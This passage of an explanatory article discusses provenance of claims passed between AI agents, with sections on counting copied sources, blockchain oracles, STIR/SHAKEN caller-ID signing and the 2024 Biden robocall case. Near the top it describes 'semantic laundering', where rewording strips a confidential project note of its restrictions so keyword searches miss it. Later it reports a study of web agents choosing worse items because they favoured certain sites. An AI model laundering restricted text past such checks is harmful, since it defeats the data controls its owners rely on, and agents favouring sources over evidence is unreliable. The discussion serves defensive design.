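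Links of this kind are more reliable than word searches, which can miss reworded text. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses "semantic laundering" in another sense, to mean rewording that removes a text's security restrictions. In its example, two rewrites turn a note about a bug in the confidential "Project Titan" into "Improved login security", which a search for the project's name no longer finds. Similarly, the summary "the cold store performed normally" may depend on fridge-17 without mentioning it.

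#### Counting sources correctly

Suppose the distributor starts with even odds on whether S-204 stayed cold. Two sources, each right 90% of the time, both say that it did. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

If the second source copied the first, its agreement was certain and adds nothing. The probability stays at 90%. Let c be the probability that the second source copied. Then

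P(right) = [0.9c + 0.81(1 − c)] / [0.9c + 0.81(1 − c) + 0.1c + 0.01(1 − c)]

| Chance that the second source copied | Probability that both are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 94.0% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

The mistake grows with the number of copies. Someone who counts ten copies of one report as ten independent reports will estimate the chance of error at about one in 3.5 billion, when it is still one in ten.

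Two valid signatures from different keys don't prove that the signed statements are independent. The warehouse and the carrier may each sign a temperature that both took from the same gateway. The distributor has to know where each signer got the data, so each record should include its sources. Similarly, the stability expert's agreement with the agent adds evidence if the two models make different errors, but not if both learned the same mistake.

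### Signed data in blockchains and telephone networks

Blockchains have a similar difficulty, called the oracle problem. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, cannot observe the outside world, so it depends on data from services called oracles. Suppose a contract pays the clinic €40,000 if S-204 rises above 8 °C. The contract can check which oracle signed a temperature, but not whether the temperature is correct. Bondar compares the situation of AI agents to this problem and adds that agents can also lose track of why a claim deserved belief.

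A common remedy is to take the middle value from several oracles. With readings of 4.1, 4.3 and 11.0 °C, the contract uses 4.3, so one faulty oracle does no harm. If two oracles rely on the same faulty probe, the readings might be 4.1, 11.0 and 11.0, and the contract would use 11.0 and pay out by mistake.

Telephone carriers in the United States sign caller identification under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, but their signatures don't vouch for what the caller says. At the highest of the system's three levels, the carrier vouches that it knows the customer and that the customer is allowed to use the number shown. At the middle level, it vouches only that it knows the customer, and at the lowest, only for where the call entered its network.

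In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with the highest level of attestation without verifying that its customer was allowed to use that number. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator.

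### False confidence and accountability

Critics of provenance argue that it makes people too confident. In TV Tech's *Why Content Provenance Won’t Solve the Trust Problem*, three Deloitte consultants point out that a genuine clip can mislead when selectively edited, as can a true quotation taken out of context. They add that people judge claims largely by whether they already trust the messenger. The article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment on whether credentials make people more credulous.

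Experiments with language models offer some support for the worry. In the study by Song and colleagues, agents on the live web often chose a worse item because it came from a website they preferred. The websites' names were genuine, so authenticating them would not have corrected the choice. In the Lingo case, a signature could have added to the deception, because a phone that displays a "verified" mark on calls signed at the highest level would have displayed it on these calls. The case doesn't show how many voters believed the calls because of such a mark.

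Supporters reply that knowing who signed a statement can be useful even when the statement is false. The consultants themselves consider legal disputes the strongest use of provenance, since it can help establish who made a file and whether anyone altered it. The Lingo settlement shows that a regulator can penalise a company for vouching carelessly. Nikon also had to answer for what it had signed, by withdrawing its certificates. But accountability works only on signers whom a court or customer can reach, and it usually comes after the harm, when a fine can't restore a lost vote or a spoiled vaccine.

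The false confidence a signature creates probably depends on how the software describes it. A release screen could show a green tick next to fridge-17's reading, or "signed by fridge-17, one probe, last calibrated in March". Both use the same valid signature, but the longer description gives a pharmacist a reason to ask for a second probe.
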